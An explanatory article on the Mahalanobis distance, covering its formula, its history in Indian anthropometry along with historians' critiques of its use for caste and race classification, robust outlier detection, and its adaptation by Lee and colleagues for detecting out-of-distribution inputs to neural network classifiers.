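# Mahalanobis distance and its use for out-of-distribution detection in neural networks

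## How the distance is computed and why Mahalanobis devised it

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far one case lies from a group of cases, or one group from another, when each case consists of several measurements. It accounts for how widely each measurement varies within the group and how the measurements vary together. The Indian statistician Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis (1893–1972) developed it in the 1920s and 1930s to compare human populations by head and body measurements. Statisticians now use it to classify cases and find outliers. In 2018, Kimin Lee and colleagues applied it to the internal features of trained image classifiers to flag inputs unlike the training data.

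In all these uses, the question is whether a case is unusual for its group. An anthropologist might compare one man's measurements in millimetres with the same measurements of 200 other men. An engineer might compare an image's feature vector, the list of numbers that one layer of a neural network computes from it, with the feature vectors of thousands of training images. The network here is a classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. If its only classes are "cat" and "truck", it will assign a chest X-ray to one of them. The X-ray is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning that it comes from a different source than the training data, and its feature vector may lie far from those of the training images.

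### The formula

With a single measurement, the distance is how far a value lies from the group's mean, or average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which is the average squared deviation from the mean. McLachlan, in *Mahalanobis Distance* (1999), gives the example of two groups whose means lie one unit apart. The distance between them is 1 if both groups have a standard deviation of 1, but 2 if both have a standard deviation of one half, because the narrower groups overlap less.

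Several measurements bring in a further quantity, the covariance, which is the average product of the deviations of two measurements. It is positive when people who are above average on one tend to be above average on the other. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and has no unit. The covariance matrix, Σ, is a square table with the variances on its diagonal and the covariances everywhere else. For a case x and a group with mean μ, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

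D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x − μ is a column of deviations, the superscript T turns the column into a row, and Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ corresponds to dividing by the variance, and with only one measurement the two are the same. The inverse exists only if no measurement is an exact linear combination of the others.

The version for two groups puts the difference between their means in place of the deviation:

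D² = (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂)

This version assumes that both groups scatter in the same way around their means, so they share one covariance matrix, called the tied covariance. Statisticians estimate it from each case's deviation from its own group's mean, because using the overall mean would count the gap between the groups as scatter.

### A worked example

Mahalanobis (1940), in *Anthropological Observations on the Anglo-Indians of Calcutta*, tabulated seven measurements of 200 men. Nasal length had a mean of 50.14 mm and a standard deviation of 4.37 mm. Upper facial length had a mean of 65.39 mm and a standard deviation of 5.10 mm. The correlation between the two was 0.6587, which makes the covariance 0.6587 × 4.37 × 5.10, or 14.68, and the covariance matrix

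| | Nasal length | Upper facial length |
|---|---|---|
| Nasal length | 19.10 | 14.68 |
| Upper facial length | 14.68 | 26.01 |

Suppose two hypothetical men both have noses 58.9 mm long, two standard deviations above average. One has an upper face 75.6 mm long, also two standard deviations above average, and the other has an upper face 55.2 mm long, two standard deviations below. In ordinary (Euclidean) distance, both men are equally far from the mean, because each differs from it by 8.74 mm in nose length and 10.20 mm in upper face length, and √(8.74² + 10.20²) is 13.4 mm.

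For two measurements the matrix formula multiplies out to

D² = (z₁² − 2r z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

where z₁ and z₂ are the deviations in standard deviations and r is the correlation. For the long-faced man, z₁ and z₂ are both 2, and D² is (4 − 5.27 + 4) / 0.566, or 4.82. For the short-faced man z₂ is −2, the middle term changes sign, and D² is 23.44. If the two lengths follow a bivariate normal distribution, the share of men farther out than a given D² is e^(−D²/2). That is about 9 men in 100 for the long-faced man and about 8 in a million for the short-faced one.

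The difference arises because the nose forms a large part of the upper face, as Mahalanobis pointed out, so a long nose normally comes with a long upper face. The short-faced man has a nose of 58.9 mm inside an upper face of 55.2 mm, which is impossible. In these data, upper face length minus nose length averages 15.3 mm, with a standard deviation of about 4.0 mm. This remainder is 16.7 mm for the long-faced man, which is ordinary, but −3.7 mm for the short-faced man, nearly five standard deviations below the mean. Each of the short-faced man's two measurements is only moderately unusual by itself, so an anthropologist who checked them one at a time, with a limit of, say, three standard deviations, would accept both.

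The correlation's effect on the distance depends on its size. Nose and face were unusually strongly correlated, as none of the other twenty correlations among the seven measurements exceeded 0.4. The table gives D² for men who are two standard deviations from the mean on both measurements in a pair.

| Pair of measurements | Correlation | D², both above the mean | D², one above and one below |
|---|---|---|---|
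| Nasal length and upper facial length | 0.6587 | 4.82 | 23.44 |
| Stature and head length | 0.3576 | 5.89 | 12.45 |
| Nasal length and nasal breadth | 0.0024 | 7.98 | 8.02 |

With no correlation at all, D² would be 8 in every case, the plain sum of the two squared standardised deviations.

### Ordinary distance after rescaling

D is the ordinary distance after the data are rescaled to have the same spread in every direction. In the example, when each length is expressed in standard deviations, both men lie √8, or 2.83, from the centre. But the group forms an elongated cloud. It is widest along the diagonal on which nose and face are long or short together, where the variance is 1 + r, or 1.6587. Across that diagonal, where one is long and the other short, the variance is only 1 − r, or 0.3413. These two diagonals are the principal directions of the standardised data. A principal direction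 is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, and its eigenvalue is the variance of the data along it. The long-faced man lies on the wide diagonal and the short-faced man on the narrow one. Dividing each squared distance by the variance in its direction gives 8 / 1.6587 = 4.82 and 8 / 0.3413 = 23.44, the same values as before.

In general, if A is a matrix for which AᵀA = Σ⁻¹, and y = A(x − μ), then D² = yᵀy, the ordinary squared distance of y from zero. The covariance matrix of y is AΣAᵀ, which is the identity matrix, so the new coordinates are uncorrelated and have unit variance. In the original coordinates, points at equal ordinary distance from the mean form a circle, or a sphere in three dimensions, while points at equal D form an ellipse or ellipsoid stretched in the directions in which the group varies most.

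Changing the units of measurement does not change D. If the anthropologist records noses in centimetres and faces in millimetres, the ordinary distance of both men from the mean drops from 13.4 to 10.2, a figure in neither unit, while their D² values stay at 4.82 and 23.44. Multiplying the measurements by any invertible matrix C turns the deviations into C(x − μ) and the covariance matrix into CΣCᵀ, and every C cancels against its inverse in the formula for D². The anthropologist could therefore also replace upper facial length with the part of the face left over after the nose, as above, and get the same D² for every man.

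### From Annandale's request to the 1936 paper

Mahalanobis trained as a physicist. According to Bhavana's *Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis*, a Cambridge tutor showed him some volumes of *Biometrika*, a journal edited by the English statistician Karl Pearson, and he bought the complete set and read it on the ship home. The First World War kept him in India, and he took a post teaching physics at Presidency College, Calcutta.

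In 1920, at the Indian Science Congress in Nagpur, the zoologist Nelson Annandale asked Mahalanobis for help with measurements of Anglo-Indians, people of mixed European and Indian descent. The first part of *Anthropological Observations on the Anglo-Indians of Calcutta* (Mahalanobis, 1922) dealt only with stature, so it did not need a way to combine several measurements or account for their correlations. It mainly compared the spread of heights in the sample with the spread in Indian castes and tribes, using the tables of the colonial ethnographer Herbert Risley. *C R Rao and Mahalanobis' distance* (Chaudhuri, 2020) therefore places the invention of D² too early by dating it to the analysis that followed Annandale's request and calling 2020 its centenary.

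The need for a distance arose in 1923–24, when he set out to compare the Anglo-Indians with other groups on many measurements at once. Pearson had recently proposed a "coefficient of racial likeness" for such comparisons. For samples of n and n′ people, with means mᵢ and m′ᵢ on the i-th measurement and a pooled variance sᵢ², it is

C² = [n n′ / (n + n′)] × [average over all measurements of (mᵢ − m′ᵢ)² / sᵢ²] − 1

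Two samples from the same population give a coefficient near zero on average. Mahalanobis (1931), in the second part of *Anthropological Observations on the Anglo-Indians of Calcutta*, recalled that he had calculated the coefficient for seven Bengal castes and the Anglo-Indians against about 30 castes and tribes from Risley's tables, and came to doubt it. The problem was the factor n n′ / (n + n′), which grows with the sample sizes. Suppose two populations differ by half a standard deviation on every measurement. With 100 people from each, C² is about 11.5; with 1,000 from each, it is about 124, though the populations are no farther apart. He wrote that the coefficient was an adequate test of whether two groups differed, but a poor measure of how much.

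According to the blog essay *anthropometry and anglo indians* (2011), critics also faulted the coefficient for treating the measurements as independent. It would count nasal length and upper facial length as two separate pieces of evidence, although nasal length makes up much of upper facial length.

In *Analysis of race-mixture in Bengal*, his presidential address to the anthropology section of the Science Congress, Mahalanobis (1925) compared groups by "caste distance", which was small for castes that closely resembled each other and large for castes that did not. He first dealt with sample size by dropping Pearson's size factor and keeping the squared differences, each divided by the variance of its measurement. According to *anthropometry and anglo indians*, this coefficient still left out the correlations, so it could not be used to distinguish the long-faced man from the short-faced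 one.

Over the next few years he worked out a probable error for the coefficient, used the coefficient on Chinese data and tested several variants on a large series of measurements from Sweden. He argued the point about sample size with Pearson in London in 1927 without persuading him, but in 1928 Pearson published a correction for sample size. *On test and measures of group divergence* (Mahalanobis, 1930) set out the theory, and McLachlan dates the distance from this paper. Its publication year is uncertain. Mahalanobis presented the work in 1929 and described the paper as still in press in February 1931, and the National Digital Library of India dates the 1930 volume of the *Journal of the Asiatic Society of Bengal* to 1933.

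By 1931 the coefficient was called D², but its formula was probably not yet final. In the foreword of that year, Mahalanobis wrote that Pearson's corrected coefficient would give practically the same results as D². Pearson's formula did not include correlations, so Mahalanobis would be unlikely to write this if D² already included them.

The Indian Statistical Institute, which Mahalanobis founded in December 1931, grew out of a small laboratory in the physics department of Presidency College. The mathematicians Raj Chandra Bose and Samarendra Nath Roy joined him there during the 1930s and later worked out the sampling distribution of D² with C. R. Rao. The word "generalised" first appears in the title of a conference paper, *On the generalised statistical distance between samples from two normal populations* (Mahalanobis and Bose, 1935). *On the generalized distance in Statistics* (Mahalanobis,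 1936) is the usual citation for the formula with the inverse covariance matrix. *anthropometry and anglo indians* dates the inclusion of correlations to 1936, though the 1935 title suggests that they may have been in use a little earlier. The problem therefore dates from 1920, a distance that does not depend on sample size from the mid-1920s, and the Mahalanobis distance as statisticians now define it from 1935–36. The British statistician R. A. Fisher also published his closely related discriminant function in 1936.

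Mahalanobis's series never included a full comparison of the Anglo-Indian measurements that had started this work. In the 1940 instalment he printed the correlations between the seven measurements, which the generalised distance required, but he put off the comparison because anthropologists measured living people in too many different ways. After a study leave in London in 1927, he had concluded that more than 70 or 80 per cent of the data collected by leading anthropologists were probably useless for comparing populations.

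### Race, caste and the judgement of historians

The work was meant to classify people by race and caste. Annandale wanted to throw light on "the origin of human races by fusion", and had tried to exclude from the sample anyone with recent ancestors he classed as "Negro" or "Mongoloid". In the 1925 address Mahalanobis asked whether the Anglo-Indians were closer to Hindus or to Muslims, and to the higher or the lower castes of Bengal. He concluded that they descended mainly from unions of Europeans with higher-caste Indians. Later scholars cited in *anthropometry and anglo indians* think he had probably measured only the upper stratum of the community, which would limit the finding to that stratum. Most of the men in the sample were indeed middle-class, many of them clerks, mechanical engineers and overseers. His claim that Bengali Brahmins resembled other Bengalis more than they resembled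 Brahmins elsewhere has held up better.

That claim was politically significant. The historian Projit Bihari Mukharji, interviewed in The Wire's *What Mahalanobis Got Right About National Identity*, considers Mahalanobis's biometric projects a form of nationalism. Some of his contemporaries used body measurements to argue that upper-caste Hindus across India were one people, while Mahalanobis used them to argue that the castes of a single region belonged together. Both sides believed that biometrics could settle who belongs to a nation, which Mukharji regards as a fantasy.

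Gould (2024) is harsher in *Measuring Race, Space and the Citizen*. He studied the 1940s survey of the United Provinces by Mahalanobis and the anthropologist D. N. Majumdar, and argues that its measures of distance "privileged Brahmanical conceptions of hierarchy" and fed into ethnic definitions of the Indian citizen. He also points out that there were other views at the time. B. R. Ambedkar, the Dalit leader and jurist, had held since 1916 that caste differences were cultural and not racial.

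*Measuring hierarchy*, a University of Leeds paper, reports that the survey's researchers criticised the older data because Risley had picked out "standard types" of each caste and rejected the outliers. His tables were the basis for the caste distances of the 1920s. Leaving out unusual people shrinks the variances, and since the formula divides by the variances, the castes come out farther apart than they were. The calculation also cannot show that the castes were the right groups to compare. Someone has to sort people into groups before computing a mean or a covariance matrix, and here the sorting came from the colonial ethnography of caste.

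## Assigning cases, grouping populations and finding outliers

### Assigning a case to a group

Once anthropologists have defined the groups, they can use D² to assign a new case to one of them. They compute each group's mean, estimate the tied covariance from all the groups together, measure the new case's D² from every mean and choose the group with the smallest value.

With two groups, the comparison reduces to one weighted sum of the measurements. The term xᵀΣ⁻¹x appears in both squared distances and cancels in their difference, so the case is nearer to group 1 if

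wᵀx > wᵀ(μ₁ + μ₂) / 2, with w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)

The boundary between the groups is therefore a straight line for two measurements and a flat plane for three.

R. A. Fisher reached the same weights by asking a different question. In *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems* (1936), he took the length and width of iris sepals and petals and asked which weighted sum of these four measurements would make the difference between two species' means as large as possible relative to the standard deviation within a species. The ratio is largest when the weights are w, or any multiple of it, and its maximum is D. Fisher called the weighted sum a discriminant function. In *The statistical utilization of multiple measurements* (1938), he described the discriminant function as giving the direction from one population to the other and Mahalanobis's statistic as giving the distance.

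That distance determines how often the rule assigns a case to the wrong group. Suppose the two groups are normally distributed, equally common and share a covariance matrix, and let Δ be the distance between their true means. Along the discriminant function, the means lie Δ standard deviations apart, with the boundary halfway between them. The rule misassigns a case that falls more than Δ/2 standard deviations from its own group's mean toward the other. This happens with probability Φ(−Δ/2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. McLachlan gives the error rate as 30.9% at Δ = 1 and 15.9% at Δ = 2. At Δ = 4 it is 2.3%.

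Fisher's figures for fifty flowers each of *Iris setosa* and *Iris versicolor* imply a D of about 10, for which the formula predicts about two errors in ten million. That prediction is unreliable because fifty flowers are too few to check whether a normal curve still fits five standard deviations from its mean. A third species, *Iris virginica*, is harder to tell from *versicolor*. Mardia (2023), in *Fisher's Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI*, reanalysed all 150 flowers and found that the best single weighted sum of the four measurements misclassified two, both *versicolor*. With only the two sepal measurements, the nearest-mean rule classified 120 of the 150 correctly. Both results somewhat overstate how accurate the rules would be on new flowers, because Mardia tested them on the same flowers used to estimate the means and covariances.

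Mardia also used D² to test the assumption of normality. For four normally distributed measurements, the square of D² should average 24. The averages for the three species were 26.5, 22.9 and 24.3, all within the range expected by chance, and a companion test found no significant skewness. Neither test checks whether the species share a covariance matrix.

Fisher's 1936 method handled only two groups. C. R. Rao extended it to any number in 1948 and, as Chaudhuri recounts, proved that it is optimal for Gaussian (normally distributed) groups with a common covariance matrix, meaning that no other rule has a lower expected loss from misclassification. If the groups are not equally common, the optimal rule subtracts 2 ln π from each D², where π is the group's share of all cases. When one of two groups contains 90% of cases, the rule assigns a case to the rarer group only if its D² from that group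 is at least 4.4 lower than its D² from the other.

Rao illustrated the problem of assigning a case to a population with the skull of a man whose skeleton was found in August 1939, in the ditch of an Iron Age camp on Highdown Hill in Sussex. The gazetteer entry *Highdown Hill* describes a man of about 40 in a cairn of chalk blocks, and dates the burial to the Iron Age from pottery at similar levels. He could still have been either an Iron Age "invader" or a "defender" from the older Bronze Age population. Rao wanted to know which population the skull more probably came from, which can be judged by comparing its D² from the mean of each. The comparison requires reference skulls that represent the two populations fairly, and it would assign the skull to the population with the nearer mean even if the man came from neither.

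When the groups' covariance matrices differ, the terms that cancelled no longer do, and the boundary becomes a curve. The optimal rule for equally common Gaussian groups is to compute D² with each group's own matrix Σₖ and choose the group with the smallest D² + ln det Σₖ. The determinant, det Σₖ, measures the group's overall spread, and for a single measurement it is the variance. Without this term, the rule would assign too many cases to widely scattered groups. Suppose group A has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and group B has mean 4 and standard deviation 3. A reading of 1.4 has a D² of 1.96 from A and only 0.75 from B, but readings near 1.4 are 1.6 times as common in A because B's members are more spread out. Adding the logarithms of the variances, 0 and 2.20, gives 1.96 for A and 2.95 for B, so the rule correctly chooses A.

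Separate covariance matrices need more data, since twelve measurements have 78 variances and covariances to estimate for every group. Transforming the measurements sometimes makes separate matrices unnecessary. For the study of teeth in *The descriptive use of discriminant functions in physical anthropology*, taking logarithms of all the measurements made the populations' covariance matrices roughly equal.

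### Grouping populations

To see how whole populations relate to each other, the analyst computes D² between every pair of group means and looks for clusters in the table. One way is to start a cluster with the closest pair and keep adding the group with the smallest average D² from those already in it, stopping when the next addition would raise the average sharply. The analyst then forms new clusters from the remaining groups.

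Mahalanobis, Majumdar and Rao (1949), in *Anthropometric survey of the United provinces, 1941*, used D² to compare 22 castes, tribes and religious communities of northern India, a total of 231 pairs. Majumdar's team had taken twelve measurements of most people, from stature to jaw width. According to Gould, the authors based most of their calculations on the eight that separated the groups most reliably, and found that three or four accounted for most of the variation. They found Brahman, artisan and tribal clusters. Within the artisan cluster, the Ahirs were closer to the Brahmans and the Chamars closer to the tribes, while Muslims and Chattris fell between the Brahman and artisan clusters.

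The Bhatu and the Habru, whom the colonial government classed as "Criminal Tribes", turned out to be close to the Brahmans. This surprised the authors, who suggested that fine features had allowed these people to move freely among the high castes. They came up with this explanation after seeing the result, and used it to keep the expected hierarchy despite the one finding that contradicted it.

The way the team found its subjects is a more serious problem. Local officials helped choose them, and Gould thinks they probably drew each caste's sample from a single village or neighbourhood. Members of a caste might then resemble each other because they lived in the same place, and D² cannot separate the effect of place from that of caste. A clustering procedure also cannot show whether the data contain any real clusters. Cormack (1971), in *A Review of Classification*, complained that researchers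 increasingly clustered large data sets, often without justification.

Small samples distort the table as well, because the D² computed from samples overestimates the true Δ². Two samples from one population will hardly ever have exactly the same mean, and since D² is a square, every chance difference counts as distance. Estimating the covariance matrix adds to the excess. For Gaussian groups with n₁ and n₂ members and p measurements,

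average sample D² = [N / (N − p − 1)] × [Δ² + p(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)], with N = n₁ + n₂ − 2

The 1949 report criticised an earlier census study whose samples, according to *Measuring hierarchy*, averaged about 64 people. With twelve measurements, two samples of 64 from the same population have an average D² of 0.42, although the true value is zero. With 1,000 people in each sample, the average is 0.02. Small groups therefore look more isolated than they are in a table that mixes large and small samples. The error formula also tends to give rates that are too low. If Δ is really 1, samples of 64 typically give an error rate of about 27%, when the best possible rate is 30.9%.

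More measurements make this worse. Adding a measurement never lowers the sample D², even if the measurement is pure noise, so a rise in D² does not show that the measurement is useful. Giles (2005), in *Ur-FORDISC, or Early Statistical Methods in Forensic Anthropology*, credits Rao's Cambridge thesis with a test of whether additional measurements add information.

To find out whether two populations differ at all, statisticians use a test that the American statistician Harold Hotelling published in 1931. His statistic is the sample D² multiplied by a factor for sample size:

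T² = [n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)] × D²

If the true means are equal, (N − p + 1)T² / (pN) follows the F-distribution with p and N − p + 1 degrees of freedom. For *setosa* and *versicolor* its value is about 625, against a 5% cut-off of about 2.5. Mahalanobis had objected to the factor in Pearson's coefficient, but it is appropriate in a test.

The bias in D² matters in clustering, because the analyst compares the D² values directly. Fisher dismissed corrections for it as unnecessary once the exact sampling distribution was available, and he was right about significance tests.

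### Finding outliers

A case can be much closer to one group than to any other and still be an outlier in that group. Detecting this requires knowing how large D² normally gets within a group. If the group is Gaussian and its mean and covariance matrix are known, D² is the sum of p independent squared standard normal variables, so it follows the chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom, which has mean p. With two measurements, 97.5% of the group's cases have a D² below 7.38. If this is the cut-off, the long-faced man of the earlier example (D² = 4.82) falls within it and the short-faced man (D² = 23.44) is flagged as an outlier. With twelve measurements, the corresponding cut-off is 23.34, so a D² of 23.44 would be only just outside it. Any such cut-off also flags 2.5% of ordinary cases.

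Suppose the Highdown skull had a D² of 30 from the Bronze Age mean and 40 from the Iron Age mean on seven measurements. If the two populations were equally likely beforehand, the odds would favour the Bronze Age by about 148 to 1. But only about one Bronze Age skull in 10,000 has a D² of 30 or more from its own mean, so the man probably belonged to neither population, or someone measured the skull wrongly.

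In practice the mean and covariance matrix come from data that may already include the outliers. For example, ten readings made up of four −1s, four 1s and two 10s have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4.32, so each 10 lies only 1.85 standard deviations from the mean and does not stand out. The other eight readings have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.07, which puts each 10 at 9.35 standard deviations from their mean. In this effect, called masking, the outliers pull the mean towards themselves and inflate the standard deviation, here by a factor of four. Making the outliers more extreme does not expose them, since two readings of a million would still lie only 1.90 standard deviations from the mean of all ten.

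McLachlan describes a variant in which the analyst leaves out each case in turn and measures its distance from the rest. This works for a single outlier, but here the second 10 remains among the other nine readings, so the distance rises only to 2.55, still within the 97.5% limit for so small a sample. *Detection and treatment of outliers for multivariate robust loss reserving* (2022) uses the term "swamping" for the reverse error, in which outliers distort the estimates so much that ordinary cases look like outliers.

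The usual remedy is the minimum covariance determinant, which Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1984. The analyst looks for the h of n cases whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, meaning the most tightly packed subset of that size, and computes the mean and covariance matrix from those alone. In the example, with h = 8, this subset is the eight readings of −1 and 1. The tightest part of a Gaussian group is narrower than the whole, so the analyst then multiplies the matrix by a correction constant. This reduces the distance of each reading of 10 from 9.35 to about 6.2, still far beyond the cut-off of 2.24 for one measurement.

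Trying every subset is impossible for all but tiny data sets, since 100 cases have about 10²⁹ subsets of 50. *A unified approach to outlier identification for mixed-type continuous/ordinal data* (2026) describes a shortcut. The procedure starts with any h cases, computes their mean and covariance matrix, measures the D² of all n cases, keeps the h cases with the smallest D², and repeats until the subset stops changing. The determinant of the covariance matrix never rises from one step to the next. The procedure can still stop at a subset that isn't the best, so it is worth running from many starting points.

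According to *Robust Causal Analysis of Linear Cyclic Systems With Hidden Confounders* (2024), the method is most robust when h is (n + p + 1)/2, rounded down, and in large samples it can then withstand outliers in nearly half the data. A larger h uses more of the good data but tolerates fewer outliers. With h = 9 in the example, the subset would have to include at least one 10, and the standard deviation would rise back to 3.48 before any correction.

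*Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (2017) compares robust and ordinary distances on real data from a set of wines with thirteen measurements each. Seven wines stood out clearly by their robust distances, while the ordinary distances flagged none. The paper also warns that the chi-squared cut-off often flags too many cases when used with robust distances, and recommends an F-distribution for small samples. Another correction, which *Streaming robust covariance estimation and sequential outlier detection* (2026) attributes to Maronna and Zamar, rescales the D² values so that their median equals the chi-squared median.

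None of this helps when there are too few cases. The deviations of n cases from their own mean span at most n − 1 dimensions, so a sample of ten people with twelve measurements each has no variance in at least three directions. Σ then has no inverse, and D² cannot be computed because its formula divides by the variance in every direction. With a few more cases, Σ has an inverse, but it is unreliable. With 20 people and twelve measurements, a new, ordinary member of the group has an average D² of about 40, when it should be about 12. *DOD* (2025) attributes the failure of classical outlier detection in high-dimensional data to this kind of instability. The minimum covariance determinant does not solve this problem, because it computes its matrix from even fewer cases.

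The usual answer is shrinkage, which mixes the sample covariance matrix S with a simpler matrix that has an inverse:

Σ̂ = (1 − α)S + αvI

Here v is the average variance of the measurements, I is the identity matrix and α is a number between 0 and 1. If v is 1 and α is 0.1, a direction with no variance in the sample gets a variance of 0.1, and a direction with a variance of 3 gets 2.8. This mixture depends on the units, so the analyst should standardise the measurements first. *Cellwise Outliers* (2026) describes a method that also resists outliers. It estimates the main principal directions robustly and regularises only the covariance of what remains.

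The size of α affects the distances most in the directions where the sample varies least, which are also the directions where a small deviation counts as unusual. Distances computed with shrinkage do not follow the chi-squared distribution, so the analyst has to set the cut-off from ordinary cases that were not used to estimate the mean or the covariance matrix.

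## Building a detector from a trained neural network

A neural network reduces each image to a feature vector, so the outlier test for skulls and wines can also work for images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the detector that later work on the Mahalanobis distance in neural networks builds on. They wanted an alternative to the classifier's own class probabilities, which can be high even for an image that belongs to none of the classes.

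### Why class probabilities are not enough

The last layer of a classifier computes one score for each class, a weighted sum of the numbers in the feature vector plus a constant. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one:

P(class c) = e^(s_c) / Σₖ e^(sₖ)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If all three scores are five times as large, the first class's probability rises to 99.3%. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores. Because they must sum to one over the known classes, no probability is left for an input that belongs to none of them.

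*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits, when given random noise, assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this is a general problem for networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a network is linear within each of a finite number of regions. If an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually stays inside a single region, where the differences between the class scores grow in proportion to the input. For almost any input, the probability of one class therefore approaches 100%.

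Pixels have a maximum brightness, so the theorem does not directly apply to images. But Hein and colleagues also took a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and tested it on the house numbers of the SVHN dataset. The highest class probability it gave each image averaged 80% for house numbers and 95% for new CIFAR-10 photographs.

That difference is still large enough to be of some use. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability as a baseline detector, which flags an input if its highest class probability falls below a threshold. Researchers usually report two measures of how well such a detector works. The AUROC is the probability that it ranks a random OOD input as stranger than a random in-distribution one, so guessing gives 50%. The TNR at 95% TPR, where "positive" means in-distribution, is the share of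 OOD inputs it catches when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. The second measure is often much lower. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, for example, had an AUROC of 85% on house numbers but a TNR of only 22%.

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) improved the baseline with a method called ODIN. It divides all the scores by a large number, the temperature, before applying softmax. At a temperature of 1,000, the ranking of inputs depends almost entirely on how far the top score exceeds the average score. ODIN also shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability, which tends to help in-distribution images more than OOD ones. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, the two changes raised the TNR on OOD images cropped from TinyImageNet from 65.3% to 95.7%. Liang and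 colleagues chose the temperature and the size of the pixel shift using 1,000 images from the same OOD dataset that they then tested on.

### The procedure

The Mahalanobis detector borrows the nudge from ODIN but replaces the softmax probability with a distance. It leaves the trained classifier as it is. The steps are:

1. Run all the training images through the network and record their feature vectors at one layer. Convolutional layers produce a grid of values for each channel, so average each grid to get one number per channel.
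2. Compute the mean feature vector of each class and the tied covariance matrix.
3. For a new image, compute D² from every class mean. The score is the smallest D² with a minus sign, so that a higher score means a more ordinary image.
4. Nudge every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that lowers this D², and compute the score again from the altered image.
5. Do the same at several other layers.
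6. Add up the layers' scores, using weights from a logistic regression.
7. Flag the image if the total is below a threshold, for example one that accepts 95% of in-distribution images that played no part in the earlier steps.

The classes share one covariance matrix partly out of necessity. The ResNet (a common type of image network) that Lee and colleagues used has 512 numbers in its last feature vector, while CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, has only 500 training images per class. A separate matrix for each class would have no inverse without shrinkage or a similar correction. The shared matrix is estimated from all 50,000 training images.

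The nudge in step 4 replaces the image x with

x̂ = x − ε sign(∇ₓ D²)

where ∇ₓ D² lists how fast D² changes with each pixel. For a small ε, D² falls by about ε times the sum of the absolute values in that list. The nudge therefore separates the two kinds of image only if D² responds more strongly to the pixels of in-distribution images. Lee and colleagues found that it helped in their experiments but did not prove that it must. It also makes the detector slower, because each layer has its own nudge and the network has to process the altered image again each time.

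Logistic regression finds the weights for the layers' scores that best predict whether an image is in-distribution. A layer whose score doesn't help gets a weight near zero. The regression has to learn from both in-distribution and OOD examples, so finishing the detector requires some OOD images. Lee and colleagues used 1,000 images from the training source and 1,000 from the OOD dataset, and chose ε from eleven values between 0 and 0.2 using the same images.

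### The Gaussian argument

Lee and colleagues justified the distance by a connection between softmax and Gaussian classes. Suppose the feature vectors f of class c are normally distributed around a mean μ_c, all classes share the covariance matrix Σ, and class c makes up a share π_c of all images. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class c is then proportional to π_c e^(−D_c²/2), where D_c² is the squared distance of f from μ_c. Multiplied out, this distance is

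D_c² = fᵀΣ⁻¹f − 2μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹f + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when the class probabilities are scaled to sum to one. What remains is

P(class c) = e^(w_cᵀf + b_c) / Σₖ e^(wₖᵀf + bₖ), with w_c = Σ⁻¹μ_c and b_c = ln π_c − μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c / 2

This is softmax applied to weighted sums of the features, which is what the last layer of a classifier computes. The cancelled term, xᵀΣ⁻¹x, also cancelled in the comparison between two groups, which is why Fisher's discriminant function has a straight boundary.

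The argument does not work in reverse, because softmax probabilities determine only the ratios between the class densities at each point, and many other distributions have the same ratios. For instance, if a feature were a count that followed a Poisson distribution with a different mean for each class, softmax would still give exactly the right probabilities, although counts are not Gaussian. Lee and colleagues therefore wrote only that the features "might" follow Gaussian distributions.

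As evidence, they classified test images by the nearest class mean in Mahalanobis distance. On CIFAR-10, their ResNet classified 94.1% of images correctly with this rule and 93.6% with softmax. On CIFAR-100, a DenseNet did somewhat worse with the nearest-mean rule (74.0%) than with softmax (77.6%). The rule also let them add new classes without retraining the network, by computing each new class's mean and updating the covariance matrix. This worked better than retraining only the softmax layer.

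These accuracies show that the class means and the tied covariance separate the classes well. They are weak evidence that the features are Gaussian, because the term fᵀΣ⁻¹f affects the distance to the nearest mean, which the detector measures, but not which mean is nearest.

To see the difference, suppose two equally common classes have means of −2 and 2 on one feature and both have a mean of 0 on a second. Within each class, the features have variances of 1 and are uncorrelated.

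| Feature vector | Probability of the second class | D² from its mean |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 99.97% | 0 |
| (2, 20) | 99.97% | 400 |
| (20, 0) | almost exactly 100% | 324 |

The second feature does not help to tell the classes apart, so it does not affect the class probabilities, even when its value is 20 standard deviations from its mean in both classes. The Mahalanobis distance uses this information, which classification discards. This does not settle whether the features must be Gaussian for the detector to work, and later researchers explained its success differently.

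### The test on house numbers

In their main test, Lee and colleagues trained a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and used SVHN as the OOD dataset. They added the nudge and the combination of layers separately, so the results show how much each contributed.

| Detector | TNR at 95% TPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 32.5% | 89.9% |
| ODIN | 86.6% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis, last features only | 54.5% | 93.9% |
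| Mahalanobis with nudge | 92.3% | 98.3% |
| Mahalanobis with layer combination | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| Mahalanobis with both | 96.4% | 99.1% |

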